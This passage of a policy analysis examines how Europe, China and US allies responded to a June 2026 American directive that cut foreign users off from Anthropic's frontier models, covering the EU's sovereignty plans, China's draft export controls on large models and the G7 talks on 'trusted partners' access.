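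Even the gigafactories lack secure funding. The Cypriot newspaper Philenews, citing Reuters, reported that the plan's future was uncertain because governments disagreed about how much of the EU's 2028–2034 budget should go to competitiveness. The late-November summit did not settle the budget. According to Ekonomist's *Brüksel'deki zirvede bütçe düğümü çözülemedi*, the Commission had proposed about €2 trillion, and European Council President António Costa offered to cut it by €204 billion. Seven governments, including those of Germany and the Netherlands, thought the cut was too small. The budget needs unanimous approval and would start only in January 2028, about a year and a half after the directive.

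The EU budget may also be hard to change once agreed. In October, von der Leyen complained that the negotiating proposal would roughly halve the budget's flexibility and fix 99.5% of spending in advance, according to Infostart's *Kényszerzubbonyt emlegetett Von der Leyen* (2026). If she is right, the EU would have little spare money to respond to another cut-off in, say, 2030.

Private investment is also weak evidence of a response. Mistral, the French company that is Europe's leading developer of AI models, was already reported to be in talks to raise €3 billion at a valuation of €20 billion when the directive arrived. The directive therefore did not prompt the talks, though it may have made investors keener.

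On 2 December, President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Rob Jetten of the Netherlands brought together Mistral and seven other companies, including Airbus, ASML and Siemens. The Greek news site Enikos reported that the eight had committed to joint AI projects, which the French presidency estimated could add up to €150 billion a year to the European economy between 2030 and 2035. The presidency was promoting the projects, so its estimate is probably generous. After the Dublin meeting, Macron had also called for European technology companies to get their first big contracts in Europe, according to cash.ch's *Von der Leyen*. That would favour European suppliers, but his call was not binding.

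### Whether to build models or secure access

European researchers agreed in June that the directive was a warning, but disagreed about how to respond. The Decoder reports statements from several of them to the Science Media Center, which collects expert comment for journalists.

Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argued that American models could be shut off at any time, sometimes for opaque reasons, and that Europe must develop and run capable models of its own. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. She warned that if Europe waited until others had built the structures, it would have almost no room left to shape them.

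Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought more investment in European AI was the wrong answer, because Europe could not compete with the United States in building models like Mythos or Fable 5. He wanted Europe to secure access to such models through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats in trade policy.

The case for building depends on whether Europe could catch up. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the previous two years and that any new competitor would lack large data centres and enough electricity. He noted that German power generation was back at its 1985 level. The electricity problem is less serious in France, which Macron says has reserved 25 gigawatts for data-centre projects. But France had only 0.9 gigawatts of data centres installed at the end of 2025, so Geiping's point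 about data centres applies there too.

CADA aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. At the low end of Woodward and Rogoyski's range, the cost of staying at the frontier would double each year, making it 32 times as high after five years. Europe would not necessarily fall behind by that ratio, because cost and capacity are different measures and chips get better. Still, tripling capacity looks like a plan for using AI more widely, not for overtaking the leading developers.

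The directive exposed a weakness in Röttger's alternative. Anthropic cut off its European customers that same evening in June because its own government had threatened it with criminal penalties. A contract with a company does not bind that government. Europe would therefore have to rely mainly on the trade threats to deter Washington from a cut-off. Data centres in Europe could help by giving American companies more to lose in a dispute. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic count on European revenue to pay for training and data centres, but suggests that this may not give Europe much leverage. Reiners recounts that the EU's top digital official asked Washington for guarantees of access this summer and got none.

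Reiners also thinks Europeans have overestimated the danger. In his view, the directive was a hasty reaction to a supposed jailbreak, and a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so in less self-destructive ways than shutting down its most profitable companies. This is a good argument against expecting deliberate blackmail, but not against preparing for another hasty reaction, which would disrupt a European hospital just as much.

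Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy took a position between Rieck's and Röttger's. For him, digital sovereignty means being able to keep using critical technology during a geopolitical conflict, and does not require self-sufficiency. By this standard, Europe would need only a model good enough to keep offices, hospitals and factories working, which is much more achievable than building one as good as Mythos. Röttger could still be right that Europe can only get the best models for the hardest tasks, such as finding unknown flaws in critical software, by negotiating.

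Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen added that Europe needs several providers of its own, because nobody should count on companies continuing to publish their models' weights. A single European company could disappoint its customers, be sold to a foreign buyer or stop releasing open models, leaving the countries that relied on it dependent again. Having several providers would make a fallback considerably more expensive.

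#### Mistral's case

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told a German government conference in Berlin on 2 November that it was "absolutely critical" for Europe to be able to produce its own reasoning models, the news agency dpa reported in the Rhein-Zeitung. He compared the effort to building up civil nuclear power. He warned that governments increasingly classed AI as a weapon, which would bring it under export controls, and that the next generation of American and Chinese models might then never reach Europe.

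China had published its draft controls about two weeks before Mensch spoke, and the United States had shown in June that it could cut off foreigners. Neither government then had a rule in force that kept its models from Europe, so the shortage he described was a prediction. He also runs the company that would gain most if Europe believed him. He may still be right, but governments should want other evidence before they pay for his solution.

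At the same conference, Tanja Rückert, the digital chief of the engineering company Bosch, suggested the narrower goal of training models on data from Europe's factories and vehicles, which foreign developers cannot find on the internet. Von der Leyen proposed something similar in Dublin, where she promised plans for AI in five strategic sectors. Such models could make European industry more competitive, but they would not replace a general-purpose model if Europe lost access to one.

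### Hosting Anthropic or running Chinese models

Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Virkkunen that the EU should try to attract Anthropic to Europe by offering legal certainty, market access and capital. The Decoder reports that the letter asked only for a review and that the Commission was unlikely to act on it. The Decoder also describes Anthropic as deeply patriotic and predicts that the Trump administration would retaliate if the company tried to leave the United States.

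A more basic problem is that Pröll's plan could work only with the consent of the United States, and Europe would have less need for the plan if the United States were willing to give it. Anthropic would have to move its closed weights to Europe, which the United States could treat as an export and forbid, perhaps with another letter. Even with a head office in Vienna, the company would still depend on American chips and on data centres in the United States.

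Running Chinese open-weight models would be much easier, since a European company could download a copy, adapt it with its own data and keep using it without anyone's permission. Reiners names Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, which he thinks perform about as well as American models and cost much less to run.

The Decoder warns that this would only exchange one dependency for another, because Chinese developers could attach new licence terms to future models or withhold the best ones. Copies that Europeans had downloaded would still run, and an ageing Chinese model may be adequate for a government that needs a fallback for a few months. But replacing American services permanently with Chinese models would leave Europe dependent on decisions in Beijing.

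The option also conflicts with Europe's policy towards China. Reiners notes that the EU now classes China as a "systemic rival", and that France and Germany are pushing for a trade tool that could close entire markets to Chinese goods. CADA's preference for open source could lead public buyers towards Chinese models, since several of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but its higher assurance levels could exclude those models because of their origin. How CADA's final text treats downloaded models may therefore matter more for Europe's cheapest fallback than any of the announced investments.

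### What EU law already allows

The EU has three existing laws that it might use to restrict models, and each has a different trigger.

The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 covers exports of goods, software and technology that have both civil and military uses. Exporters need a licence for anything on a common EU list, whether they ship it or transfer it electronically. The EU would have to add frontier models to this list to control their export throughout the Union. The regulation lets a member state act sooner by requiring a licence for an unlisted item on grounds of public security. France could in principle do this for Mistral's unpublished weights. However, the regulation largely exempts technology in the public domain, and Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so a European export control would restrict little. It would also hurt a company that European governments are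 trying to help.

The Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 allows the EU to retaliate against a country that uses trade or investment measures to force a change in European policy. The Commission investigates, the member states decide by qualified majority whether there has been coercion, and the EU tries to negotiate. If negotiation fails, the Commission can impose countermeasures, including tariffs, export restrictions, limits on services and exclusion from public contracts.

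The June directive probably did not meet the definition, because Washington asked Europe for nothing. The instrument would fit much better if the United States threatened to cut off Europe's access to Claude unless the EU weakened its digital rules, which Washington has been pressing it to do. The EU could then exclude American AI services from public contracts, which would be a retaliatory inbound barrier. It could also restrict exports of ASML's machines.

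The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, lets the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the European market if the company has broken its obligations or the model poses a serious risk on a European scale. The same grounds apply to European, American and Chinese models. If a new model helped amateurs to attack hospitals, the Commission could use this power against it. The Commission would have a weak legal case for using the power to punish the United States, since it acknowledges in its own memorandum on CADA that the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". The act also does not let the EU stop foreigners from using a European model outside Europe.

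These laws allow the EU to penalize a cut-off or keep a model out, but none of them can make an American company continue or resume serving Europeans.

No EU institution or member government appears to have proposed using any of the three to restrict models in response to the directive. Among researchers, Röttger came closest when he called for credible trade threats, but he named no particular law. In October von der Leyen announced work on a faster response to economic coercion against member states, which could include limiting access to the single market. She was discussing trade imbalances with China and did not mention AI. Such a mechanism could still make a European threat over AI more believable, because the existing instrument may take months to use.

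### Announcements, fallback capacity and barriers

Europe has mostly announced fallback capacity and has not walled itself off, though one draft law would partly wall off some government work.

| Measure | State in early December 2026 | What it would be |
|---|---|---|
| CADA's higher assurance levels | Under negotiation, with adoption planned for late 2027 | An inbound barrier for some public contracts, possibly also for critical private services |
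| Revised Chips Act | Under negotiation, with adoption planned for spring 2027 | Support for domestic supply |
| Seven AI gigafactories | Planned, held up by the budget dispute | Fallback capacity |
| Joint projects of the eight companies | Pledged | Fallback capacity, if they produce general-purpose models |
| Faster response to economic coercion | In preparation | A possible basis for trade barriers |

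Europe already has some fallback capacity, including Mistral's models, downloaded open weights, and "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers. All of these predate June, so they are not a response to the directive.

Protection against a cut-off fits best of the four explanations for a second restriction. European officials kept talking about dependence on foreign suppliers long after Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Their plans predate the directive and cover suppliers from every non-EU country. A retaliatory measure would have targeted American companies, probably within weeks, and the EU would have offered to drop it once access returned. There is no sign of imitation either, since no European government is known to have proposed barring foreigners from using European models.

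The directive was also just one of several reasons for European worry. Politico's June article, as relayed by 24 Chasa, traced the push for independence to President Trump's behaviour over Greenland and the EU–US trade deal during the previous year. Without the directive, the Commission would still have proposed CADA and Parliament would still be amending it, but AI might have received less time in Dublin and the amendments on critical services might have been weaker. The Commission had written CADA's four levels before the June cut-off, so it would be misleading to describe the act as Europe's answer to the cut-off, even if it passes in late 2027 with strict ownership rules.

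## How China came to draft export controls on its own models

China, unlike most of Europe, has frontier models it could withhold. On 16 October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's export catalogue, including 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. If the proposal becomes final, some Chinese companies will need a licence to send a model's weights abroad, but foreigners will still be able to use the same models over the internet.

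### What took effect in October and what is still a draft

The Commerce Ministry explained when it revised the catalogue in July 2025 that companies can freely export any technology not on the prohibited or licensed lists, as long as they register the contract. Akin notes that the catalogue is separate from China's controls on goods with both civil and military uses.

Only one part of the announcement is in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies, even if the export was already under way. The rule applies when they sell a technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad or let it come under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. On the form, they report who will receive the technology and for what purpose.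 According to ChinaTalk (2026), the form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases and to code shared within a corporate group.

Registering an export is different from getting a licence for it. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal describes registration as a way for the government to learn what companies are exporting and to guard against risks. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration system, and thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license.

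The first companies cleared registration quickly. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cited a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October. The same account claimed in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* that both then completed their open-source releases and overseas licences. The government had an interest in publicising a smooth start, but the two cases are some evidence that registration has not worked as a ban.

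The rest of the announcement is a proposal. The public could comment until 15 November, and a few days later *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (Global Times, 2026) confirmed that the consultation had ended. China does not appear to have published a final catalogue by the end of November.

The final rules could take a long time. The ministry published an earlier draft at the end of 2022 and the final version on 21 December 2023. According to the law firm Han Kun, officials dropped more entries from that draft before finalising it, and narrowed some of the new ones on advanced technology after companies commented. If they follow the same course this time, companies may have to register exports until late 2027, and the final rules may be milder than the draft.

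### Prohibited and licensed AI technologies

Jincheng Tongda & Neal count six AI entries that the draft would prohibit and 17 that would need a licence. Akin's summary groups them roughly as follows.

| Area | Export prohibited | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack and defence | AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |
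| Large models | Models offered as a service after training on "core data" | Models offered as a service after training on "important data"; the core technology of models that meet a test of size or rank |
| Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Methods for planning tasks, using tools and coordinating several agents |
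| AI-generated content | Certain systems that verify whether content is authentic | Highly accurate detection systems; ways of hiding information in images and video |
| Speech and language | None | Recognising people by voice; translation involving Chinese and minority languages |
| Chips and computing | None | Design of advanced AI and memory chips; methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips |

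Many of these entries apply only above a stated level of performance. For AI chips, The Straits Times reports that the draft covers designs for 14-nanometre or more advanced manufacturing processes, and those that use certain methods of stacking chips. The draft does not cover products made with a listed technology, so a company could sell a finished chip abroad without a licence for its design.

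The Commerce Ministry calls the list "precise and limited" and says companies could still export the vast majority of AI technology freely. That is plausible for AI as a whole, since most AI products are nowhere near these thresholds, but it is less reassuring about the most capable models.

### Which models the draft would cover

The draft controls would cover any model that met one of three tests: 10²⁶ operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten. The licence requirement would apply to the model's weights, source code, architecture design, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), and methods for training it and running it efficiently. A Chinese developer would therefore need a licence even to share only its training methods with a foreign partner.

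The operations test has no effect yet, because the largest Chinese training runs would have to grow about fivefold to reach it. But the parameter test already covers four models, according to ChinaTalk, which used estimates from the research group Epoch AI: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models above or near one trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed the threshold. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters. The threshold could therefore cover most leading Chinese models within a few years. The ministry has promised to take technologies off the list as they become outdated, which would require raising the parameter threshold from time to time.

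The ranking test is much vaguer. It refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, without naming any. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised skill, how often people use it, its safety, its training efficiency or something else. A cheap, popular model that is far from the most capable could therefore qualify on usage alone. The test also applies at the time of export, so a company could agree a deal while its model ranked twelfth and need a licence by the time it delivered the weights. Nobody can list every model that meets the test until the ministry says which rankings count.

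The draft does not cover anything already public, so businesses abroad can keep using and copying Kimi K3's weights. The rule would mainly affect the parts of K3 that Moonshot has kept private, and it would matter more for the next model.

#### Models trained on sensitive data

Two further entries classify models by their training data rather than their size. The draft would prohibit the export of models that companies train on core data, the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and offer as services. Exporting a model trained on important data, the next category down, would require a licence. The Straits Times cites the Chinese internet regulator's definition of important data, which covers information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

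Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that this applies even if the data never leave China. A small model trained on restricted maps or hospital records could therefore need a licence, although the same model trained on public web pages would not. The draft makes two exceptions for important data:

- It makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, and the model also meets conditions on security. The data must not substantially improve research capabilities in the field concerned, and the model must not reproduce the data in its answers.
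- Anyone could lawfully have obtained the data from public sources.

For a model trained on 20 trillion words, 0.1% would be 20 billion words, so the other conditions are likely to matter more than the percentage. These exceptions apply only to the data entry, so a model with more than two trillion parameters would need a licence however harmless its training data. The Straits Times' report combines the data and parameter tests into one, but Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both list them separately.

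### One model offered abroad in four ways

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a new model with 2.4 trillion parameters, published nothing about it, and used no core or important data. The company could offer the model to foreigners in four ways.

| How foreigners would get the model | Under the proposed catalogue | Registration since 16 October |
|---|---|---|
| Through an API, from servers in China | No export licence | Probably not required |
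| As weights that anyone can download | Licence, granted automatically | Required in practice, judging by DeepSeek and MiniMax |
| From the company's own servers abroad | Licence, which officials could grant automatically | Unclear |
| Under licence to a foreign firm | Ordinary licence application | Required |

The ministry mainly considers whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A customer in Jakarta who uses an API to send questions to servers in China receives answers but not the model's weights, so nothing restricted has moved. Xinhua quotes a ministry spokesperson applying the same reasoning to apps, websites and online business software. The spokesperson gave this assurance only for models in the licensed category, not for prohibited ones, such as a model trained on core data.

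Publishing a model's weights for download would count as an export, because people abroad could run the model themselves. But the ministry proposes automatic licences for open-source releases. According to its published answers, a company could export the weights almost as soon as it files. Once the weights are public, the company would need no further permission.

A Chinese company might put a copy of its model on its own servers in Singapore to give customers there faster answers. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that moving the weights to Singapore would be an export even if the company kept complete control of them. The ministry regards this as relatively low-risk and says it could qualify for an automatic licence. It is less clear whether the company has to register such a move now, because nobody is buying the technology. If a Singaporean subsidiary needed a licence from the company to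 use the model, the company would probably have to register the move.

If a German bank wanted to license the model and run it on its own servers, the Chinese company would have to apply for an ordinary export licence and could be refused. This would apply even though the company still owned the intellectual property, because the bank would have the weights.

The company could therefore publish the weights for everyone more easily than it could send them to one bank. The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had the same odd result. This result gives Chinese developers a reason to keep publishing their models, at least while the automatic licences last.

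Some arrangements fall between these four. Z.ai offers models through American cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, whose servers are not its own. It might need an ordinary licence to offer a new, unpublished model of this size there. The ministry also excludes "lightweight" models that run on a phone or laptop, but it has not defined the term. The full 2.4-trillion-parameter model almost certainly would not qualify, but a compressed copy might.

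The draft also proposes automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources, for having chips made abroad and for work on international standards. A Chinese laboratory might therefore be able to share model weights with a university in São Paulo for a joint project, even if it could not easily sell them to a Brazilian company. According to the ministry's published answers, members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted, would get further help with exports for training, shared technology and joint rule-making.

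All of this depends on details the ministry has yet to publish. Officials could later attach conditions to the automatic licence or stop granting it. The draft would therefore give Beijing a legal way to stop future open-weight releases, even though it proposes to let them continue for now.

### How the Chinese and American designs differ

The June 2026 directive stopped foreigners from using two named models, while the Chinese draft would let foreigners use restricted models but would control who gets a copy. A hospital in Toronto that used Claude Fable 5 lost access to it within hours. Under the Chinese draft, the same hospital could keep using a Chinese model through an API or keep running weights it had already downloaded.

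The directive depended on nationality, while the Chinese draft depends mainly on whether technology leaves the country. The draft names no target country, although it would give members of the World AI Cooperation Organization easier treatment. Anthropic got a private letter and 90 minutes to comply, while Chinese companies got published criteria and 30 days to comment. The Chinese registration requirement did take effect on the day of the announcement, but it did not stop exports.

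Each design would affect different users. American companies mostly sell hosted access, so the directive disrupted their ordinary customers. Chinese companies have won users abroad by publishing weights, so a strict version of the draft would affect businesses that want to run the next model themselves. Those businesses could still use it through an API, but they would lose the protection of having their own copy.

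If more foreign customers relied on servers in China, Beijing could also cut them off, which it cannot do to customers who run open weights themselves. There is no good evidence that the ministries designed the draft for this purpose. If they had, they probably would not have offered automatic licences for open-source releases, which let customers avoid Chinese servers.

The draft is much more like the AI Diffusion Rule than like the June directive, since the draft and the rule both control unpublished weights but not hosted access. If Chinese officials copied an American design, they probably copied the January 2025 rule, which the United States never enforced.

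### Whether the American restrictions prompted the draft

#### Signs of retaliation

Taiwan's United Daily News presented the draft in its headline as a counterattack against American restrictions on AI chips. China's Commerce Ministry called the draft routine and denied that it was aimed at any country. The denial alone proves little, but the text partly supports it, because a Brazilian company would need the same licence as an American one.

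The timing also does not fit retaliation against the June directive. The draft came four months after the directive and three and a half months after the United States withdrew it. China retaliated against the American chip controls of December 2024 within one day and named the United States as the target. American chip controls date from 2022, so they cannot easily explain why China acted on models in October 2026. Nor can the American rule on remote access to computing power, which BIS issued a month after the Chinese draft.

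Relations between the two governments were also improving in some respects. On 25 September the United States announced that the two countries would set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. The Chinese draft appeared three weeks later. In answers published that day, the Commerce Ministry called for talks with other countries about the spread of AI technology and the danger of losing control of it, but did not mention the new dialogue. China may have wanted something to bargain with, or to show that it was dealing with these risks itself. Either motive fits the timing, and either could have led China to draft the controls without the June directive.

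After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, American officials accused the company of distilling it from leading American models and threatened sanctions. MOFCOM accused the United States of politicising trade and stigmatising Chinese companies. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the ministry also defended distillation as common practice in both countries. If China had drafted the controls in retaliation, it would probably have restricted something that American companies needed. The draft still lets them use Chinese models through an API and collect the answers, so it would not prevent them from distilling those models.

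#### Signs of imitation

The number 10²⁶ is the clearest American element in the draft. ChinaTalk traces it to an executive order President Biden issued in 2023, and says the AI Diffusion Rule and a Californian AI safety law took it from there. Chinese officials would probably have picked a lower threshold if they had set it only to suit their own industry, because no Chinese model has reached 10²⁶. They also added a test of two trillion parameters, which suits Chinese models better, so the result looks like an American rule adapted to local conditions.

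However, the shared number does not link the draft to the June directive, which contained no threshold. The number had also been public for three years, so officials who wanted a recognised definition of a very large model could have borrowed it for any reason, including to carry out a policy they had already chosen.

The ministry said that it had followed international practice in drafting the controls, and that all major economies had restricted exports in these fields to some degree. Chinese officials cite international practice for controls of many kinds, so the statement is better evidence of how the ministry defends export controls than of whether it copied these ones from other states. In late November it used much the same words to justify controls on legged robots, according to The Standard's *China to impose export controls on some legged robots, related items*.

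In July 2026 the press reported talks between the Chinese government and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. These talks fit a reaction to the June directive more closely, since they came within weeks of it. The Commerce Ministry later confirmed that it had listened to major companies before publishing the draft, but did not name them. Chinese officials knew about the directive. A Shenzhen government trade bulletin listed it on 22 June and its withdrawal in the issue of 6 July.

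But knowing about the directive does not show that officials acted because of it. The 22 June bulletin that reported it covered dozens of foreign trade measures, and also reported that the United States was holding off on blacklisting more than a hundred Chinese companies. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, which gave officials a domestic reason to talk to model developers that month. If they already had a draft by then, they must have started it before July, and perhaps before the directive.

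#### Older Chinese reasons

China has restricted exports of some AI technology since 2020, when it added algorithms to its export control catalogue during the TikTok dispute. This gave Beijing a say in any sale of the app, because the buyer would want the algorithm that recommends videos. American pressure probably affected the timing, but officials gained a lasting power over Chinese technology that they could also use in other disputes.

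Officials have also loosened the catalogue since then. In the 2023 revision, they cut it from 164 entries to 134, and Han Kun judged the changes good news for internet and AI companies with business abroad. That revision came 14 months after the first American chip controls. If American restrictions reliably led China to restrict its own AI, the catalogue should have become stricter.

The July 2025 revision did not add frontier models either. Its main addition was technology for making battery materials. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) takes this as a sign that China was confident it led the world in that field. The decision to propose controls on frontier models therefore became public some time in the following 15 months. Chinese models improved a lot over that period, and China tends to restrict technologies once it has something that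 others want. The solar entries in Announcement 48 fit this pattern. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors said in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times that the draft was more than routine maintenance and targeted industries where China has a growing edge.

During the same 15 months, the sale of Manus gave officials another reason to draft controls. In December 2025, six months before the June directive, Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. The Commerce Ministry reviewed the deal, the government conducted a security review, and the sale was reversed. ChinaTalk argues that the draft turns this case into a general rule by requiring companies to register when Chinese technology comes under foreign control. Under the final catalogue, a similar sale could need an export licence, and moving the head office to Singapore would not avoid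 it.

The Manus case explains the draft's rule on changes of ownership better than anything the United States did in June. It also explains why the draft covers methods for building agents, since Manus built agents. It explains less about the thresholds for large models, because Meta was buying an agent company rather than a frontier model.

#### Protecting technology or preventing attacks

ChinaTalk classifies the controls on frontier models, chip design and computing clusters as mainly a way to protect intellectual property. The draft supports this reading, because it lets foreigners use a model without seeing how it works. It treats biomedicine similarly. According to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), a Chinese company could not sell a foreign firm its reusable platform for developing gene therapies, but it could still license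 the platform or sell treatments based on it. Since nobody had cut China off from a gene-therapy platform in June, the ministries seem to have applied one general idea to several industries, which makes it less likely that they designed the AI rules in response to Anthropic's case.

The automatic licence for open-source releases is the main difficulty for this explanation, since a company that publishes its weights gives away valuable property. But it gives away only part of that property, and the draft also covers unpublished code and methods. Officials may be content to control what foreigners can buy and let companies decide what to publish.

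The ministry gave safety as its first reason. It warned that non-state actors or malicious entities could use AI that writes malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The United States had similar fears in June. Advances in AI's ability to find software flaws alarmed both governments, so a common cause is plausible, and China might have restricted these tools even if Washington had done nothing.

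That accounts well for the prohibition on malicious-code generators and the licences for tools that find vulnerabilities, but much less well for the rest of the draft. A criminal abroad could still use a restricted general-purpose model through an API, although the provider could watch for and refuse suspicious requests. If the company published the weights under an automatic licence, the same criminal could run the model without supervision. The draft makes open release easier than a sale to a German bank, whereas a government that mainly feared misuse would have made it harder.

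#### How much the directive probably mattered

The June directive was probably a minor cause of the Chinese draft. The older reasons explain more of the draft's contents, and a rule prompted by the directive alone would not have included silicon wafers and gene therapy. In the same week, the ministry announced controls on drones, tunnel-boring machines and dredgers, according to Akin. The directive may still have made controls on frontier models look more normal, which would have weakened objections from Chinese companies and foreign governments. It may also have persuaded officials to finish an existing plan sooner. No document or official statement confirms either effect.

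American policy over a longer period probably mattered more. The threat to TikTok led China to put algorithms in its catalogue, and the AI Diffusion Rule and the order before it provided a ready-made threshold. Years of American export controls on chips also gave Chinese officials a reason to want similar tools. This evidence suggests that American restrictions affected how China controls its models more than whether it does.

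The final catalogue could change that judgement. The American rule on remote computing came out on 16 November, the day after comments on the draft closed, and China promised to respond to it. If the ministries now dropped the automatic licences for open-source releases, or added stricter terms only for American companies, retaliation would explain the final rule much better than it explains the draft.

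## Other allies and the offer of guaranteed access

Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India had much less to withhold than China when the United States cut off foreign users in June. They could lobby for an exemption, pay for alternatives, or move closer to Washington in the hope of better treatment. In theory, a promise of continued access would make these steps unnecessary. The Europeans asked for one, but Washington has not given it.

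### How five allies responded

Britain announced its main new AI funding on 8 June, four days before the directive. The plan was worth £1.1 billion, according to *美国封锁Anthropic部分模型境外访问，盟友加快AI主权布局* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. More than £750 million would go to a national AI supercomputer, due to open to British researchers and start-ups in 2030. This included £400 million for new kinds of chips, of which the government meant to spend £150 million that summer on chips for running trained models. Another £120 million would support innovation in AI hardware. The directive cannot have caused the plan, which came first, but it may make the plan harder for a later government to cut.

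After the directive, Britain mainly tried to regain access. Yicai reported that Prime Minister Keir Starmer was lobbying Washington and that his AI adviser, Jade Leung, was coordinating talks between the two governments and Anthropic. British officials expected the United States to replace the general ban with finer controls, and wanted Britain on any list of approved countries. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, took a tougher line in public, arguing that Britain's own AI capacity was vital to its national security and technological sovereignty. Britain could reasonably seek both access and its own capacity, since a supercomputer that opens in 2030 would not help in a 2027 cut-off. In July, Saran (2026) concluded in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* that Britain could not rely on its allies and should fix its funding for start-ups and build more of the technology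 itself.

On 14 June, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described the loss of Fable and Mythos under the directive as what can happen when countries rely too much on particular models. He compared the loss to the 2008 financial crisis, which exposed how closely banks depended on one another, and called for redundancy and diversity.

But Canada had started looking for other partners before June. The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025) records that Canada and the EU shared an interest in "advancing digital sovereignty over technology, data, and digital infrastructure". In February 2026 Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, which the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes as a way for trusted partners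 to cooperate on advanced technologies.

By mid-October the EU and Canada were preparing a broader partnership pact. Reiners sees this as an attempt to strengthen their bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. The directive probably made the pact more attractive, but the two sides had already been moving toward it for at least six months.

Japan, South Korea and India moved closer to the United States, or at least stayed close. On 15 November all three, along with Britain, signed the San Francisco Declaration, a statement on protecting AI supply chains. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the full text. The declaration does not mention the June directive, so it cannot show whether Japan, South Korea or India has also funded domestic models because of what happened to Anthropic's users.

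India had already faced an American restriction as a middle-tier country under the AI Diffusion Rule. After the United States dropped the rule, India joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, at the AI Impact Summit in early 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the group as part of an effort to spread American AI abroad and displace Chinese technology, and expected Indian officials to welcome that effort. India's case suggests that an ally may respond to a restriction by seeking better terms from the country that imposed it, at least once the restriction is gone.

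The British plan pays for computing power, Canada's agreements add partners, and the San Francisco Declaration sets out shared principles. None of these measures is an outbound control or stops foreigners from using domestic models, though one of the five governments could still have tightened its own export rules on some narrower technology.

The declaration could lead to outbound controls later. Its signatories define "sensitive technologies" to include software and knowledge that would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. The unpublished weights of a frontier model would fit that definition. They also reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their policies to protect such technologies. If the signatories jointly controlled model weights, they would probably aim the controls at China, and would be adopting them at American urging, as American partners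 did with encryption in 1998. Restrictions would then have spread among allies through cooperation with the United States rather than fear of it.

### The "trusted partners" scheme

The G7 summit at Evian began three days after the directive, which gave allied leaders an early chance to ask for their access back. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cited three diplomats who said leaders had discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. According to The Jerusalem Post, several delegations raised the idea of wider access with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, around the opening dinner. One source said the partners could be countries or companies.

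Who regained access would depend on whether the United States approved whole countries or individual companies. If Britain were a trusted partner, every British hospital, university and small business might regain access. If only companies qualified, a large British bank might regain access while a nearby hospital did not. American officials would find it easier to vet a few hundred companies than a whole population, and could remove one company without offending its government.

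The French president, Emmanuel Macron, pushed hardest in public for access. On 17 June he led talks with other leaders and technology executives about how to deploy the most advanced models through trusted partners, and he had discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Macron told reporters that he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access like a light, Newsday (2026) reported. The French government also worried that allies could lose these models just when they needed better tools to protect their energy, water and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026).

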